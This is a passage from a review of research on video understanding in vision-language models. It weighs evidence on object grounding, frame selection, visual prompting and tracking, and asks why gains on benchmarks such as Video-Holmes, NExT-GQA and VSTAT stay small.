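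| Complete method | 83.3 | 42.5 |

Citing random objects did not help, so any benefit must depend on choosing the right ones. The version without the search got about half of the full gain on both benchmarks, but it is unclear whether it can serve as a control for grounding. Wu, Zha and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning "without explicit grounding", yet they also say that its imitation stage used reasoning from the search, which would mean it learned from cited objects. Either way, the full method's 1.9-point advantage over it combines the effects of objects, search and a different reward.

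The Video-Holmes figure may also be too high. The benchmark has seven question types, and only one improved by more than the reported overall gain of 3.7 points. The unweighted average of the seven gains is 2.2 points. If the true gain is close to that, the complete method was barely better than the version without the search.

NExT-GQA checks whether a model finds the right part of the video as well as whether it answers correctly. After training designed to connect the two, the model answered 77.9 per cent of questions correctly, up from 74.4. It both answered correctly and located the evidence for only 32.1 per cent of questions, so most of its correct answers came without correctly located evidence.

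The model can also find and track the right objects but still answer incorrectly. In one video of an artist at work, it correctly found a cup of water and followed the artist's hand, but answered that the water was for moistening the paint when it was for cleaning the brush.

### Taking a closer look

Other methods try to improve how a model perceives detail without naming objects. Clark and colleagues tested a simple version on Molmo2-8B without retraining it. An image encoder scores how well each frame matches the question. The best-matching frames, and some from other parts of the video, keep their usual 81 tokens, and the rest are cut to nine. This lets the model process up to 368 frames with about as many tokens as it normally uses for 128.

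The average on long videos rose from 64.6 to 65.7 per cent, and the average on short ones fell from 69.8 to 69.6. When Clark and colleagues spaced the detailed frames at regular intervals instead, the long-video score fell to 63.9. The model therefore benefits from extra detail only when it is in the right places. The benefit is modest, and the encoder can only find frames that look relevant to the question, whereas in a shell game every frame matches the question equally well.

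VisReflect applies a similar idea inside the model, which looks again at selected visual features before it answers. It gained 4.1 per cent on image benchmarks but only 1.8 per cent on video. Looking again can't recover things that the sampled frames never showed, or changes that no single feature contains, so the smaller gain on video makes sense if many video errors are of these kinds.

MotionSight adds visual prompts to the frames to make motion easier to notice. In an experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, models could name hidden shapes only after an algorithm had drawn the boundaries of the motion, which suggests why such prompts can work. The algorithm did the part of the task that the models couldn't, so success with these prompts doesn't mean that a model has become better at perceiving motion.

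VideoPerceiver trains a model on videos in which other frames have replaced the key ones. For example, a clip of a basketball shot might lose the frames in which the ball goes through the hoop. The players, court and hoop would still be visible, so a model that guesses from the setting would describe both versions the same way. Training it to tell them apart encourages it to use the brief event itself, much as Kim and colleagues' reversed clips encouraged models to use direction. A good control would replace frames at random, to separate the effect of the missing event from that of extra practice with damaged videos.

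### Why VSTAT scores hardly moved

Molmo2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B were both trained on Molmo2's object tracks, but each scored less than two points above Qwen3-VL-8B on VSTAT. Nearly every VSTAT question requires following something through a clip, so the gap should be larger if learning to track objects improved a model's understanding of events in general.

Models may be able to track objects but not use that ability when they answer a question. Molmo2 didn't use it on the shell game until Liu and Lee trained it to answer from the paths it wrote out. But writing out paths helped much less on the real videos of TOC-Bench, so unused ability is unlikely to explain all of the models' errors.

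Tracking may also be the wrong skill for many of the questions. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini's most common mistake on VSTAT was misidentifying events. A perfect track of a volleyball player shows where she was throughout the rally, but not when she touched the ball. Molmo2's pointing data includes actions and events, but annotators marked them on frames half a second apart, and some events in VSTAT last a fifth of a second. The codec input could in principle capture such brief changes, but An and colleagues used it only for training on captions of long videos, and a caption of a ten-minute video is unlikely to mention them.

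A third possibility is that the models did improve but VSTAT is too hard to show it, because errors add up over a sequence. In a shell game with ten random swaps, a model that went from missing 40 per cent of the swaps to missing 20 per cent would score only about two points higher.
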